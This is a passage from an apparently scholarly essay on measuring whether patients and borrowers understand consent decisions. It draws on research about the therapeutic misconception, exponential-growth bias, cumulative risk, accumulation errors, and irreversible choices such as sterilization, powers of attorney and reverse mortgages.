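The psychiatrist Scott Kim has argued most persistently that researchers overstate the therapeutic misconception. His team interviewed people in a Parkinson's disease trial in which half the participants received gene therapy through brain surgery and the other half had a sham operation, with a hole drilled in the skull but nothing put into the brain. *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* (2013) reports that 83% correctly answered 50% when asked about "a participant's" chance of getting the sham operation, but only 55% did when asked about their own chance.

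The participants who failed to give the number made comments instead, such as "I'd be disappointed if I don't get the real thing." Those who gave the right number made the same kinds of comments, so a strict marker might be wrong to conclude that more than a quarter of the participants understood the odds but did not accept that they applied to themselves. Kim compares the participants to fans of a losing team who say it has a good chance on Saturday. The fans know the league table, but people expect a fan to back the team in a conversation about sport.

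The argument is persuasive that the comments are not proof of a mistake, but it does not show that the other 45% knew their own chances. The interviewer could have found out by acknowledging the comment and asking again for a number.

Kim, Wilson and De Vries also tested the question about the purpose of the research in *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* (2015). They described an invented phase I trial for the nerve disease ALS to members of the public online, 100 in the first survey and 135 in the second. Many thought the question was about their own reasons for joining. Only 2.5% of those who understood the question as intended showed the misconception. Of those who seemed to have it, 91.4% had understood the question differently.

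These results show that "What is the purpose of this study?" is a poor test on its own. They are weaker evidence about how many real patients have the misconception, because nobody in the survey was ill or had a doctor who might seem to be choosing a treatment for them. The misconception may also cause the misreading, since people who believe the trial exists to treat them have no reason to separate its purpose from their own.

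Appelbaum, replying to a related study by Kim's group, dismissed the wider project as "academic revisionism". He also cited unpublished figures showing that people on a list of volunteers interested in research had significantly less of the misconception than patients newly recruited from a clinic. If that holds generally, studies of such volunteers will understate the misconception among patients.

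### Believing that one will beat the odds

A patient can also know the average chance and sincerely believe that her own is better. Psychologists call this *unrealistic optimism* when it comes from a bias rather than a real advantage. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues (2011) looked for it by asking patients to compare themselves with others in the same trial. According to OncLive's *Excessive optimism plagues early cancer studies*, nearly all of the 72 patients had blood cancers or a related bone marrow disease.

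Most of the cancer trial volunteers Jansen and colleagues studied said they were more likely than other volunteers to have their cancer controlled and to gain some health benefit, and less likely to be harmed by the drugs. Most also said they understood that the trial's purpose was to gain knowledge, not to treat them. The study found no significant relationship between understanding the purpose and unrealistic optimism, so explaining the purpose better may do little to reduce that optimism.

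No more than half of a group can have better chances than its typical member, so if most people say they do, some of them must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which ones, because a younger patient with a milder form of the disease may really have better odds. Some people may also be expressing hope rather than stating what they believe, since "I'll do better than most" is a natural thing to say when trying to stay positive.

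Philosophers and bioethicists disagree about whether unrealistic optimism undermines autonomy. Some think it does because it leads people to choices they would not otherwise make. Others, as *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* explains, think it harms autonomy only when the resulting choice clearly conflicts with the patient's values and goals.

### One patient, three questions

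Suppose Elena is about to join a phase I cancer trial. The investigator has told her that tumours shrink in about 5 of every 100 participants, and she puts her own chance at 70%. Taken alone, that answer could come from error, unrealistic optimism or a wish to sound hopeful. An interviewer can learn more by asking three questions, in this order:

1. "If 100 people like you join this trial, how many will have their tumours shrink?"
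2. "What do you think the chance is that yours will shrink?"
3. "What are you hoping for, and how does that compare with the number you just gave me?"

| The average patient's chance | My chance | My hope | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in 100 | 70% | "That it works for me, as it does for most people." | Error about the trial |
| 5 in 100 | 70% | "That it shrinks, and I really think it will. I'm stronger than most patients." | Unrealistic optimism |
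| 5 in 100 | 70% | "To be one of the five. I say 70 because I have to stay positive." | Expression |
| 5 in 100 | 5% | "To be one of the five." | Accurate belief, with hope |

In the top row, Elena applies the figure to herself but has the figure wrong. Her problem is one of memory or comprehension, so the interviewer should show her the information sheet and ask again. The two middle rows contain identical numbers and differ only in her explanation, so a form that collected only percentages would not distinguish them.

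If her explanation is unclear, the interviewer could ask, "If your sister had to plan the next six months around your real chances, what number would you give her?" An answer of 5% would suggest that her earlier 70% expressed hope rather than belief. If she still says 70%, the interviewer should ask why before calling her unrealistic. She might have a reason her doctor would accept, such as her tumour having the mutation the drug targets, though that evidence would have to be strong to justify so large a jump.

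Asking Elena about 100 people first keeps her from anchoring on a hopeful number, which may have happened in Weinfurt's third group. Her answers won't show whether she has the therapeutic misconception in the narrow sense, since Susan could give the same percentages as Mark. To check for it, the interviewer could ask, "If this dose isn't helping you, can the doctor raise it?" If Elena replies, "Of course, they'll do whatever is best for me," she has described ordinary care. A question about what the staff will do leaves less room for a hopeful answer than a question about her odds.

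The interviewer can also let the participant talk about her motives before asking about the researchers' aims. Kim, Schrock and colleagues, in *An Approach to Evaluating the Therapeutic Misconception*, recommend exploring the two together, because an isolated remark about getting better may be her reason for joining, even if the interviewer asked about something else.

### From odds to consequences

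A badly worded question can suggest a failure of appreciation where there is none, just as a quiz can miss a real one. If an interviewer asks the kidney patient, "Will this drug harm you?" and she says, "No, I'll be fine," the answer may be bravado. It would be more useful to ask what she will do if her next blood test is worse, because she has to use her beliefs about the drug to answer sensibly. A patient too frightened to make plans may still answer badly, so the interviewer should again ask for her reasons.

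Accurate beliefs about the odds are not enough either. For *The Primary Reasons People Participate in Maternal‐Fetal Phase I Clinical Trials*, Brown, Riddle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 parents who had joined trials of treatments given before birth for severe genetic diseases. One father, Hamid, called himself "very optimistic to the point of unrealism" and said he could not have slept otherwise. "I know it's very stupid to think like that," he said of his hope that his family would be a shining example. A confidence scale would have made him look badly informed, even though he described his own optimism more precisely than most questionnaires could measure it.

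Another father, Hao, was not surprised when the experimental treatment failed. He had also known that his daughter would need regular blood transfusions after birth. But he had not foreseen how many needles it would take to find a vein, how much of the family's time the visits would take, or how he would feel watching her. "I didn't imagine it would be this hard," he said. He and his wife did not regret their decision. No question about percentages would have revealed what he had missed, but an interviewer might have come closer by asking him to describe an ordinary month with a child who needed transfusions.

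## Compounding consequences and how to test for them

Like Hao, many patients and borrowers agree to a series of steps that each look small but together cause harm. People use "compounding" to describe at least three ways steps can add up, and each needs a different test question.

| What happens | Example | Typical wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on growth | $100 grows by 10% a year for 20 years | $300 | $673 |
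| Repeated risk | A drug carries a 5% risk of harm in each of ten years | 5%, or 50% | A 40% chance of harm at least once |
| Accumulation | A household overspends by $500 in January, $400 in February, $300 in March and $200 in April | Its debt is shrinking | Its debt has grown from $500 to $1,400 |

Only growth on growth is compounding in the strict sense, where the total exceeds a straight-line estimate. Interest earns interest, so the $100 is multiplied by 1.1 twenty times and becomes 6.7 times as large. With repeated risk, adding the yearly chances gives too high a total, because a person who suffers the harm twice still counts only once. Multiplying the yearly chances of escaping the harm gives the correct result. Over ten years, 0.95^10 is about 0.60, so the chance of suffering the harm at least once is about 0.40. Accumulation requires only addition, and people get it wrong by confusing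 the amount added each month with the total.

### Growth on growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to treat this kind of growth as linear or nearly linear. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on it in 1975, according to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They asked people to continue a growing series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people typically answered as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. Someone who used exactly a fifth would expect $100 growing at 10% a year to reach only $146 after 20 years, which is its actual value after four.

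This task may be a poor basis for a consent test. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents a classic experiment as a case of flawed research. The experiment dates from about 45 years before the covid pandemic, and scientists increasingly cited it during the pandemic. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did much better with falling series than with rising ones, though only about a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers answered correctly. It suggests that continuing a rising series is so difficult that the task hardly distinguishes one person from another.

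Stango and Zinman (2009) brought the idea into economics in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*. They took their measure from American household surveys of 1977 and 1983, which asked people what interest rate a set of loan repayments implied. About 98% gave too low a rate. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman found that the typical consumer underestimated a 50% annual rate by about thirty percentage points.

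That error may not come entirely from ignoring interest on interest. Suppose a shop lends someone $1,000 and she repays $100 a month for a year. She may say the rate is 20%, because she pays $200 in interest on $1,000, but this ignores the fact that the loan shrinks as she repays it. She owes the full $1,000 for only the first month, so the true rate is about 35%. The question therefore tests something borrowers need to know, but it is a poor test of compounding alone. Levy and Tasoff add that the answer depends on what rates people think are normal and takes several steps of arithmetic.

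### Estimating the bias from an answer

Levy and Tasoff built a model with a single parameter, α (alpha), for how accurately a person perceives compounding. If $1 grows at a rate *i* for *T* periods, the person perceives its final value as:

(1 + α*i*)^*T* + (1 − α)*iT*

When α is 1, the second part disappears and the formula gives the correct value, (1 + *i*)^*T*. When α is 0, it gives the straight line, 1 + *iT*. In between, it gives a value as if part of the interest went back into the account and the rest was set aside, earning nothing.

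One of their test questions asks what $100 will be worth after growing by 10% a period for 20 periods. Suppose Maria answers $400, four times the original sum. Her α solves (1 + 0.1α)^20 + 2(1 − α) = 4. Setting α to 0.6 makes the left side 4.01, so her α is about 0.6.

| α | Answer to the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | $300 |
| 0.25 | $314 |
| 0.5 | $365 |
| 0.75 | $475 |
| 1 | $673 |

The table shows why a single answer gives an unreliable estimate of α. Someone who says "about $300" could have an α anywhere from 0 to 0.25. The formula also never gives less than $300, so a wild guess of $150 gets an α of 0, even though the person who made it was not extrapolating in a straight line.

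Levy and Tasoff therefore asked ten questions of 569 people from a panel chosen to represent the United States. They paid participants for accuracy and let them take a week and use any tools they liked. A third had an α of 0, and only 4% were fully correct. The median was probably between 0.52 and 0.65, which corresponds to an answer of roughly $370 to $420 on the question above. Some of the zeros certainly reflect real straight-line thinking, because on questions where the interest rate alternated between two values, 17% of answers were exactly the figures that a straight line gives.

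Even ten questions are not enough to classify an individual reliably. Of 126 people who had an α of 0 on the first set and then answered a similar set without help, 78 (62%) had an α of 0 again. A bank that used one sitting to decide who needed a longer explanation would misclassify many people.

People do not seem to know they have the bias. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people in a laboratory overestimated how well they could answer such questions, even with a spreadsheet. This may explain why few pay for help. Asking a borrower whether she understands how interest builds up would therefore be even less useful than asking a patient whether she understands a consent form, because the people who most need the explanation may not think they need it.

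### How the wording changes the result

How common the bias is depends on the question, so no single figure applies. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment on the spread of a disease in which some people read how fast cases grew each day and others read how long cases took to double.

| Question | Underestimated, given the growth rate | Underestimated, given the doubling time |
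|---|---|---|
| Cases when they grow 9% a day (doubling in 8 days) | 65% | 41% |
| Cases when they grow 26% a day (doubling in 3 days) | 90% | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth from 26% to 9% | 94% | 87% |

The last row matters most for consent, because the decision usually requires comparing two courses of action. Among people who read growth rates, the median guess was that slowing the disease would prevent 8,600 cases, when the true figure was about 986,000. A tester can't infer this error from people's other answers. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a similar experiment in which 66% of one group and 76% of another gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts.

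Graphs with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, can help too. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people still badly underestimated exponential growth during the covid pandemic, when it was constantly in the news, but came close to the right figure when the graph had a logarithmic scale. More people will pass a test that uses doubling times or logarithmic graphs, but they may still misjudge the loan they are about to sign if the agreement states only a yearly percentage.

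The length of the period matters for the same reason. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised loans at "1 percent per day". A debt that compounds at that rate grows to nearly 38 times its original size in a year, but someone who simply added 1 percent of the original loan for each day would expect it to be less than five times as large.

### Repeated risks

A small difference in yearly risk between two drugs can become a large one over several years. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) compares a blood pressure drug that harms 1% of users a year with one that harms 3%. Over ten years, the chance of harm is about 10% with the first drug and 26% with the second.

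People make two opposite mistakes with such risks. Some assume that a risk of 5% a year is still 5% over ten years. Others multiply it by the number of years, which gives 50% over ten years and an impossible 125% over 25. In experiments by Doyle (1997), which McCloy and colleagues describe, multiplying was the most common method, and nobody used the correct method to find the chance of at least one harmful event.

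Whether these results are alarming depends on how the tester marks the answers. In one earlier study, only one or two people in a hundred got the exact figure. Yet most of Doyle's participants knew that the risk rises with time; 16% missed this for natural disasters and 28% for contraceptive failure. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years also works well for small risks. For a risk of 1% a year over ten years, it gives 10%, while the exact figure is 9.6%. A patient who multiplies has grasped what she needs for most decisions, but one who thinks the risk stays at 1% has not, and marking both simply as wrong fails to distinguish them.

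McCloy and colleagues found a way to improve the answers. They gave 37 people, mostly students in Dublin, problems such as one about an eye infection that strikes 30% of a village each year. One group had to follow the people who were still unharmed:

1. Of 1,000 villagers, how many escape infection in the first year? (700)
2. Of those 700, how many also escape in the second year? (490)
3. Of those 490, how many also escape in the third year? (343)

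The other group answered questions about all 1,000 villagers each time. When asked how many escaped harm over all three years, the people who had followed the unharmed villagers solved an average of 2.3 of the three problems, compared with 1.3 in the other group. Stating the risks as "30 out of every 100" instead of "30%" made no reliable difference.

These steps are a good way to explain a risk, but they also show the patient how to work it out. An interviewer who wants to know what a patient has grasped should ask about the ten-year risk before going through the steps.

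All these calculations assume that each year's risk is independent of the last, which is often untrue of real treatments. If a drug harms only people with a certain gene, and does so in the first year, a patient who has taken it safely for a year faces little further risk, and "still 5%" is the right answer for ten years. The question has to state that the risk is the same each year for everyone not yet harmed. Otherwise, a patient who knows more about the drug than the test writer may lose marks for a correct answer.

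### Totals that rise while the additions fall

Researchers who study accumulation call the total a *stock* and whatever adds to it or drains it a *flow*. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and the drain are flows. As long as more water comes in than goes out, the level rises, even while someone is slowly closing the tap.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed a graph of how many people entered and left a shop each minute for half an hour to 173 students at MIT and Harvard, all of whom had studied calculus. Nearly all could read it: 96% found the minute when most people entered and 95% the minute when most left. But only 44% could say when the shop was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

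The question about the fullest minute needs no calculation. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered afterwards, so the shop was fullest at minute 13. Yet 29% of the students chose minute 8, when the crowd was growing fastest. They had matched the peak of the total to the peak of the flow, a shortcut that Cronin and colleagues call the *correlation heuristic*. The researchers later asked 282 students to draw how the number of people in a shop changed over time. Of those who drew it wrongly, 71% copied the shape of the flow.

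The results did not support several simpler explanations for the students' errors. Students did no better with tables than with graphs, and fewer numbers did not clearly help. Problems about bathtubs or cars did not help either, although those groups were small. Letting students leave early if they answered correctly also made no difference, and students who were told they were wrong still needed an average of 4.6 attempts to answer both questions about the total correctly.

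In the simplest version, ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left, and students wrote down how many were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen of 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. A few may have thought that "how many people are in the store each minute" meant the change per minute. But in a second problem, none of the 18 could find the minute when the most people were inside, while about half of those who had counted correctly could, so misreading probably doesn't explain all the errors.

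The kidney patient could easily make the same mistake. If her doctor halves the dose, she may expect the damage to fall by half, but it will keep rising, only more slowly, because her kidneys do not heal. An interviewer could ask her, "After we halve your dose, will the total damage to your kidneys go down, stay the same or keep going up?" Teaching people to answer such questions may be hard. *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control* notes that many attempts to correct the error, including analogies and redesigned graphs, have had little or no success.

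### Whether these are only arithmetic tests

Someone might know that unpaid debts grow faster and faster yet fail all these questions, or pass them all without ever thinking of her own credit card. If that happens often, the scores measure arithmetic more than a grasp of consequences.

Poor arithmetic is certainly part of the problem. When Levy and Tasoff asked what regular savings would be worth, a third of the answers were less than the total paid in, which no belief about compounding can explain. *Consumer Misunderstanding of Credit Card Use, Payments, and Debt* found that people underestimate how long a debt will last when the payments barely cover the interest, and that people with weak numerical skills underestimate it more.

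But arithmetic doesn't fully explain the errors. Levy and Tasoff included a question with only one period of growth, which requires arithmetic but no compounding. About three quarters of people got it right, and neither mistakes on it nor education was related to α. The shop experiments also suggest this, since the students were good at mathematics and didn't need any to find the minute when the shop was fullest.

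None of these studies tested for the person who fails the sum but knows that debts run away. To find her, a tester would have to ask about the same idea with and without the calculation, and then about her own affairs:

- **Direction:** "You borrow $1,000 at 10% a year and pay nothing back. After 20 years, will you owe less than twice as much interest as after ten years, exactly twice as much, or more than twice as much?"
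- **Size:** "How much will you owe after 20 years? You may use this calculator."
- **A new case:** "A man owes $1,000 on a card that charges 2% a month. He pays $20 a month and buys nothing more. When will he have cleared the debt?"
- **Her own life:** "Here is your last card statement. If you go on paying what you pay now, what will you owe in a year?"

The correct answer to the direction question is "more than twice", because the interest is about $1,600 after ten years and $5,700 after 20. The question tests the gist of compounding, but someone who guesses has a one in three chance of being right. The man in the new case will never clear his debt, because his monthly payment of $20 covers only the interest. If he paid $25 a month, he would need 82 payments, not the 40 you get by dividing $1,000 by $25.

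Someone who knows that compounding increases a debt, but misjudges by how much, may be wary of a long loan and still be unable to choose between two of them. How much this matters depends on the loan. At 5% for five years, $100 grows to $125 with simple interest and about $128 with annual compounding. The tester should therefore use the rate and period of the loan the person is about to accept. With a more extreme textbook example, people could fail the test over a mistake that would cost them almost nothing on their own loan.

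### Whether scores predict what people do

The best evidence of a link with behaviour comes from household finance. Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other characteristics. They saw little sign that their measure was just a stand-in for financial sophistication. Levy and Tasoff had savings records for 296 of their participants. Among people of similar income, education and age, those with an α of 1 had 55% to 90% more assets than those with an α of 0.

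These are correlations, and saving could be what improves understanding, because savers see interest build up over years of statements. Misunderstanding is also hard to infer from behaviour. A woman may take a payday loan because she misjudges how fast the debt grows, because she cares much more about this month than next year, or because her rent is due.

Experiments that correct a mistake and then measure what changes come closer to showing cause. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of covid cases on each of five days in March 2020. On average, their guesses rose almost in a straight line, starting too high and ending too low, and underestimated the growth by 46%. According to the title, correcting such misperceptions increased support for distancing, though people who support the policy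 may not stay at home.

Han and Yin (2025), in *Interest Rate Misperceptions in the Credit Card Market*, found that texting borrowers the true interest cost of their card debt reduced that debt by more than 10%. People evidently care about the cost once they know it. But the message gave them the answer, so the result does not show that those who could have calculated it themselves would have borrowed less. It does suggest that a clinic or bank that can calculate the total should disclose it as well as the yearly rate.

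There is less evidence for the other two kinds of question. McCloy et al. and Cronin et al. compared different versions of their problems but did not check whether people who failed them took more risks with their health or ran up larger debts.

Researchers who use behaviour to check understanding will have to choose the behaviour carefully. In *The semblance of success in nudging consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2025) made it harder for credit card holders to find the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. After six months, the share who paid exactly the minimum had fallen by 23%, but debt had not fallen significantly, partly because many cardholders chose to pay only slightly more than the minimum. Judging cardholders' understanding by their minimum payments would have shown a clear improvement, even though nobody had explained anything to the cardholders.

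## Irreversible consequences and the handing over of authority

A cardholder who has misjudged her debt can start paying more next month, but the kidney patient cannot regain the function she has lost, however well she understands the drug by then. A decision can be hard to undo for at least four reasons, and a person may grasp one while missing another.

| Why it is hard to undo | Example | A question that would test it |
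|---|---|---|
| The change is physically permanent | Kidney damage that does not heal | "If you stop the drug next year, what will happen to the damage you already have?" |
| Undoing it costs more the longer you wait | A loan against a house, with interest building up | "What would you have to pay to get out of this in one year? And in ten?" |
| You can undo it only until a deadline | Consent to an operation, which a patient can withdraw until the surgeon begins | "When is your last chance to change your mind, and what would you have to do?" |
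| The law lets you undo it, but you may lose the ability to notice that you should | Giving a relative control of your money in the early stages of dementia | "If your son began misusing your money in five years' time, how would you find out?" |

### Whether women know that sterilization is permanent

In tubal sterilization, a surgeon blocks, cuts or removes a woman's fallopian tubes. She can change her mind at any time before the operation. Afterwards, a surgeon can sometimes rejoin the tubes, but this surgery is expensive and often fails, and it is impossible if the tubes were completely removed. Doctors therefore tell women to treat sterilization as permanent.

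According to NEJM Clinician, American women must sign a standard consent form 30 days before a sterilization paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The gynaecologist Nikki Zite helped develop a questionnaire to find out what these women know, in which they mark statements "true", "false" or "don't know".

Zite also worked on a trial with 350 pregnant women who were considering sterilization after the birth. In *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women*, Borrero, Mosley and colleagues (2024) gave half of the women a roughly 15-minute online guide to the operation and its alternatives, while the other half had only their usual care. Every woman then responded to ten statements, two of them about permanence, and did so again in the last third of pregnancy.

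| Statement, shortened (both are false) | Usual care: right at first | Usual care: right later | Guide: right at first | Guide: right later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor can easily reverse the procedure | 39.3% | 54.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |
| The tubes are likely to "come untied" or grow back together | 33.7% | 40.9% | 86.6% | 69.5% |

The first column covers women who were considering sterilization, rather than women who had consented to it. Fewer than half had received any counselling about it during the pregnancy, and only two of the 178 had signed the Medicaid form. The later figures are more troubling because about 86% of the women in usual care had by then talked to a clinician about contraception or sterilization, yet nearly half still did not know that reversal is difficult.

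The researchers counted "don't know" as incorrect, so the scores do not separate doubt from a false belief. Both statements are also false, so a habit of agreeing would lower the scores, as it may in QuIC. A clinic should check these two answers separately from the total score, because a woman could miss both and still score 80%, above the 76.5% average in the group that used the guide.

On average, the women in usual care felt fairly well informed about their options, scoring 25 on a scale from 0 (feeling fully informed) to 100 (not feeling informed at all).

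Patients can still misunderstand an operation's consequences after having it. Borrero and colleagues cite an earlier study of women who had undergone tubal sterilization, in which nearly half believed that reversal surgery could easily restore their fertility.

The consent form is partly responsible. The standard version requires a ninth-grade reading level, and NEJM Clinician describes a simplified one at sixth-grade level. Zite's team compared the two in a randomized trial of 201 women, *Use of a low-literacy informed consent form to improve women's understanding* (2011). With no counselling beyond the form, women who received the simplified version did 15.7 percentage points better on permanence. The gap was larger for two facts about paperwork, at 23.6 points for how long a woman must wait after signing and 33.7 points for when the form expires. These deadlines matter because a woman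 who signs too late may not get the operation she wants. But a total score that included them would overstate how well the simplified form explained permanence.

All of these questions test knowledge of facts. A woman who correctly marks "a doctor can easily reverse the procedure" as false may never have imagined wanting it reversed. An interviewer could ask, "Suppose that in eight years you are with a new partner and you both want a baby. What could you do?" A good answer would mention that surgery or fertility treatment might help, that either could be too expensive, and that both might fail.

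The question has to prompt discussion without becoming an obstacle to sterilization. The rules are strict because doctors and officials in the United States have a history of sterilizing poor and minority women under coercion. But a clinician who kept asking until a woman gave up on being sterilized would also be taking the decision away from her.

### What a donor of a power of attorney must understand

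A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the *donor*, authorizes another, the *attorney*, to act for her. English common law used to protect donors by ending the power automatically when they lost mental capacity. But that was when many of them needed it most, and The National Archives' *J, Re (Enduring Power of Attorney)* records that people widely saw the rule as a defect. An Act of 1985 introduced *enduring* powers, which continue after the donor loses capacity. According to *Lasting powers of attorney*, a new law replaced them with *lasting* powers from October 2007.

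An enduring power creates the fourth kind of irreversibility. In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), the judge, Leonard Hoffmann, had to decide whether people who could no longer manage their own affairs could still grant one. He held that they could if they understood what the power was and what it would do. He accepted a list of four points that someone should ordinarily explain to the donor, and that the evidence should show she has understood:

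1. The attorney will be able to take complete authority over her affairs.
2. The attorney will in general be able to do anything with her property that she could have done herself.
3. The authority will continue if she becomes mentally incapable.
4. If that happens, she will not be able to revoke it without confirmation by the court.

The list is still used in Northern Ireland, where a judgment published by Judiciary NI (2026) describes a doctor relying on the same four points to assess a donor. The list compares well with most consent quizzes because half of it covers what will happen once the donor can no longer object. But all four points are facts about the law, and a donor who has just heard them could repeat them without understanding them. To find out whether she understands the second point, a solicitor could ask whether her attorney could sell her house while she was in hospital.

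The courts use a different list for lasting powers. Law Journals' *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022) reports that the judge, Poole, thought donors should understand at least what a lasting power is, why they want one, whom they are appointing, why they have chosen that person, and what powers they are giving. Two of the five points concern the donor's own reasons, which she cannot copy from a form. The list does not expressly include the difficulty of getting out of the arrangement later. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 partly addresses this omission by requiring that a person be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way.

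In practice, the check is the opinion of one person, the *certificate provider*, who is either someone who has known the donor well for at least two years or a professional with relevant skills. The provider signs the form to confirm that the donor understands the purpose of the power and how much authority it gives, that nobody is defrauding or pressuring her, and that nothing else prevents her from making it. The Act sets no questions or pass mark, so the check depends on how careful the provider is. An hour's conversation may reveal more than any quiz would, but a careless provider may ask only whether the donor is happy to sign.

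Good questions would focus on consequences that are not written on the form. *Capacity to execute a lasting power of attorney* (Griffith, 2024) explains that, unless the donor adds restrictions, an attorney for health and care has authority to make all the donor's decisions in those areas except those about life-sustaining treatment. The certificate provider could point to the empty space on the form and ask, "You've left this blank. What will your daughter be able to decide?"

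The man whose lasting power of attorney was in dispute before Poole is an example of the fourth kind of irreversibility. Community Living Magazine's *When power of attorney is invalid* reports that he used local buses and could dress and feed himself, but did not understand what authority the document gave or why anyone might need to revoke it. He also did not want it revoked or want anyone else looking into his finances. The law allowed him to revoke it, but he could not recognize that he might need to.

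A donor who can remember the relevant information only briefly may still have capacity to make a lasting power of attorney. This is fair to people with poor memories, who would otherwise lose the right to choose who looks after them. But a donor who forgets the arrangement by the following week cannot supervise it, so someone else will have to do so.

### Appointing a proxy with dementia

Scott Kim, Jason Karlawish and colleagues studied delegation directly by developing the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Assessment, which tests whether someone can choose another person to make decisions about research for her. The thinking behind it comes from a proposal by Kim and Paul Appelbaum, which Appel (2022), in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy*, summarizes. After a full explanation, the person should be able to:

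- understand the main facts about the research and apply them to herself;
- say whether she would appoint a proxy, and name one;
- explain why she chose that person.

These requirements are close to the four-abilities model. The first covers the facts and how they apply to the patient, and the last requires a reason, but none directly tests whether the patient grasps what might follow from the appointment. A patient could say, "I'd choose my daughter, because she's always looked after me," without realizing that her daughter might agree to something she herself would refuse. An interviewer could find out by asking, "If your daughter said yes to brain surgery and you would have said no, what would happen?"

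In 2011 Kim's team reported interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. According to The Hospitalist, five psychiatrists independently watched every interview and judged whether each patient could appoint a proxy, consent to a lower-risk drug trial and consent to a higher-risk trial involving brain surgery. They found 82 patients able to consent to the drug trial. Kim reports in *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity* that 38% of the 106 who could not, or about 40 people, could still appoint a proxy, as could 55% of those unable to consent to the surgery trial.

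Kim concludes that people diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease can usually still validly appoint someone to make decisions for them. This makes sense, because a woman may know which of her children she trusts long after she can no longer follow an explanation of placebos.

However, the figures depend heavily on the psychiatrists' judgment. On consent to the drug trial, all five agreed about only 45% of the patients, and they split three to two on 23%. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists ranged from a kappa of 0.17, barely better than chance, to 0.64. There was also no independent standard for how much a person must understand to appoint a proxy. Psychiatrists who thought that naming a trusted relative was enough would judge more patients able to appoint one than psychiatrists who wanted patients to foresee disagreements.

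Other writers have proposed lower standards for appointing someone to make treatment decisions. Mark Navin and colleagues, for example, would require only that the patient consistently choose the same person and have a basic idea of what an agent does. Standards also differ widely among American states. Vermont requires a basic understanding of what it means to have someone else make health decisions and of who would be suitable, while New York presumes every adult competent to appoint an agent unless a court has found otherwise or appointed a guardian.

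Appel thinks a low standard is especially easy to justify when the patient can revoke the document at any time. This is true for a patient who is recovering from an operation and will soon be able to check what her agent did. The right to revoke is much less reassuring in progressive dementia, because it is useful only to someone who can tell that something has gone wrong.

Appel's proposal deals with part of this problem by varying how closely clinicians examine an appointment. If the patient names the relative who would have decided for her anyway, little changes and a light check is enough. If she wants to replace an agent she chose earlier, for no obvious reason, clinicians should examine the choice much more closely. Scrutiny is then greatest where a mistake, or pressure from a new carer, would do the most damage. The proposal gives less protection to a patient whose default decision-maker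 is the relative most likely to exploit her.

### Questions for people borrowing against their homes

A reverse mortgage lets older homeowners borrow against their house without making monthly payments. Interest is added to the debt, and the loan usually falls due when the borrower dies, sells the house or moves out. Before getting a loan insured by the US government, borrowers must see an independent counsellor, who has to check that they understand it.

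The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sets out the rules in its *Handbook 7610.1* (2023). *HECM 101*, a training session for counsellors by Badua, Ames and colleagues, gives April 2024 as the date the current edition took effect. The counsellor must ask ten questions during the conversation, in the client's own terms and without making them feel like an exam. The client must answer five correctly to get a certificate, and the lender cannot proceed without it. The questions below are shortened from HUD's list.

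| Question | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Who owns your house once you have the loan? | A fact |
| When does the loan have to be repaid? | A fact |
| Can the lender require monthly payments? | A fact, with a yes-or-no answer |
| What may happen if you don't keep up your responsibilities as a homeowner? | A consequence that the counsellor has probably just explained |
| How would you pay for taxes and repairs if you had used up all the loan money? | A consequence for the client's own life |
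| If you sell the house and repay the loan, will enough be left to pay for your move? | A consequence that depends on how much the debt has grown |

The last two questions are among the best in any consent test discussed so far. They are open-ended, concern the client's own future and require her to combine facts about the loan with facts about her finances. HUD also tells counsellors to record difficulties with the answers, which is more useful than a score alone.

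The pass mark undermines much of this, because a client can reach five out of ten on ownership, repayment dates and similar facts without knowing how she would pay for a new roof. Counsellors may also prompt her, or explain the point and ask again, so a right answer may show only that she remembers what she was just told. When a couple borrows, the counsellor may have them take turns answering, so they could pass together even if neither understands half the loan.

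No question on the printed list directly asks how the debt grows. Counsellors do have to discuss "rising debt/falling equity" and provide a schedule of the balance, and HUD's *HECM Protocol Chapter 5, Section A* (2011) already required software that showed the client's equity shrinking year by year. But a client may not have understood the schedule she received. At 7% a year, a debt of $100,000 grows to about $197,000 in ten years and $387,000 in 20, while a straight-line estimate for 20 years gives $240,000. Someone who expects to sell the house at 85 and move near her children could underestimate her debt by nearly $150,000. The counsellor could hide the schedule and ask, "Roughly what will you owe in ten years, and in 20?"

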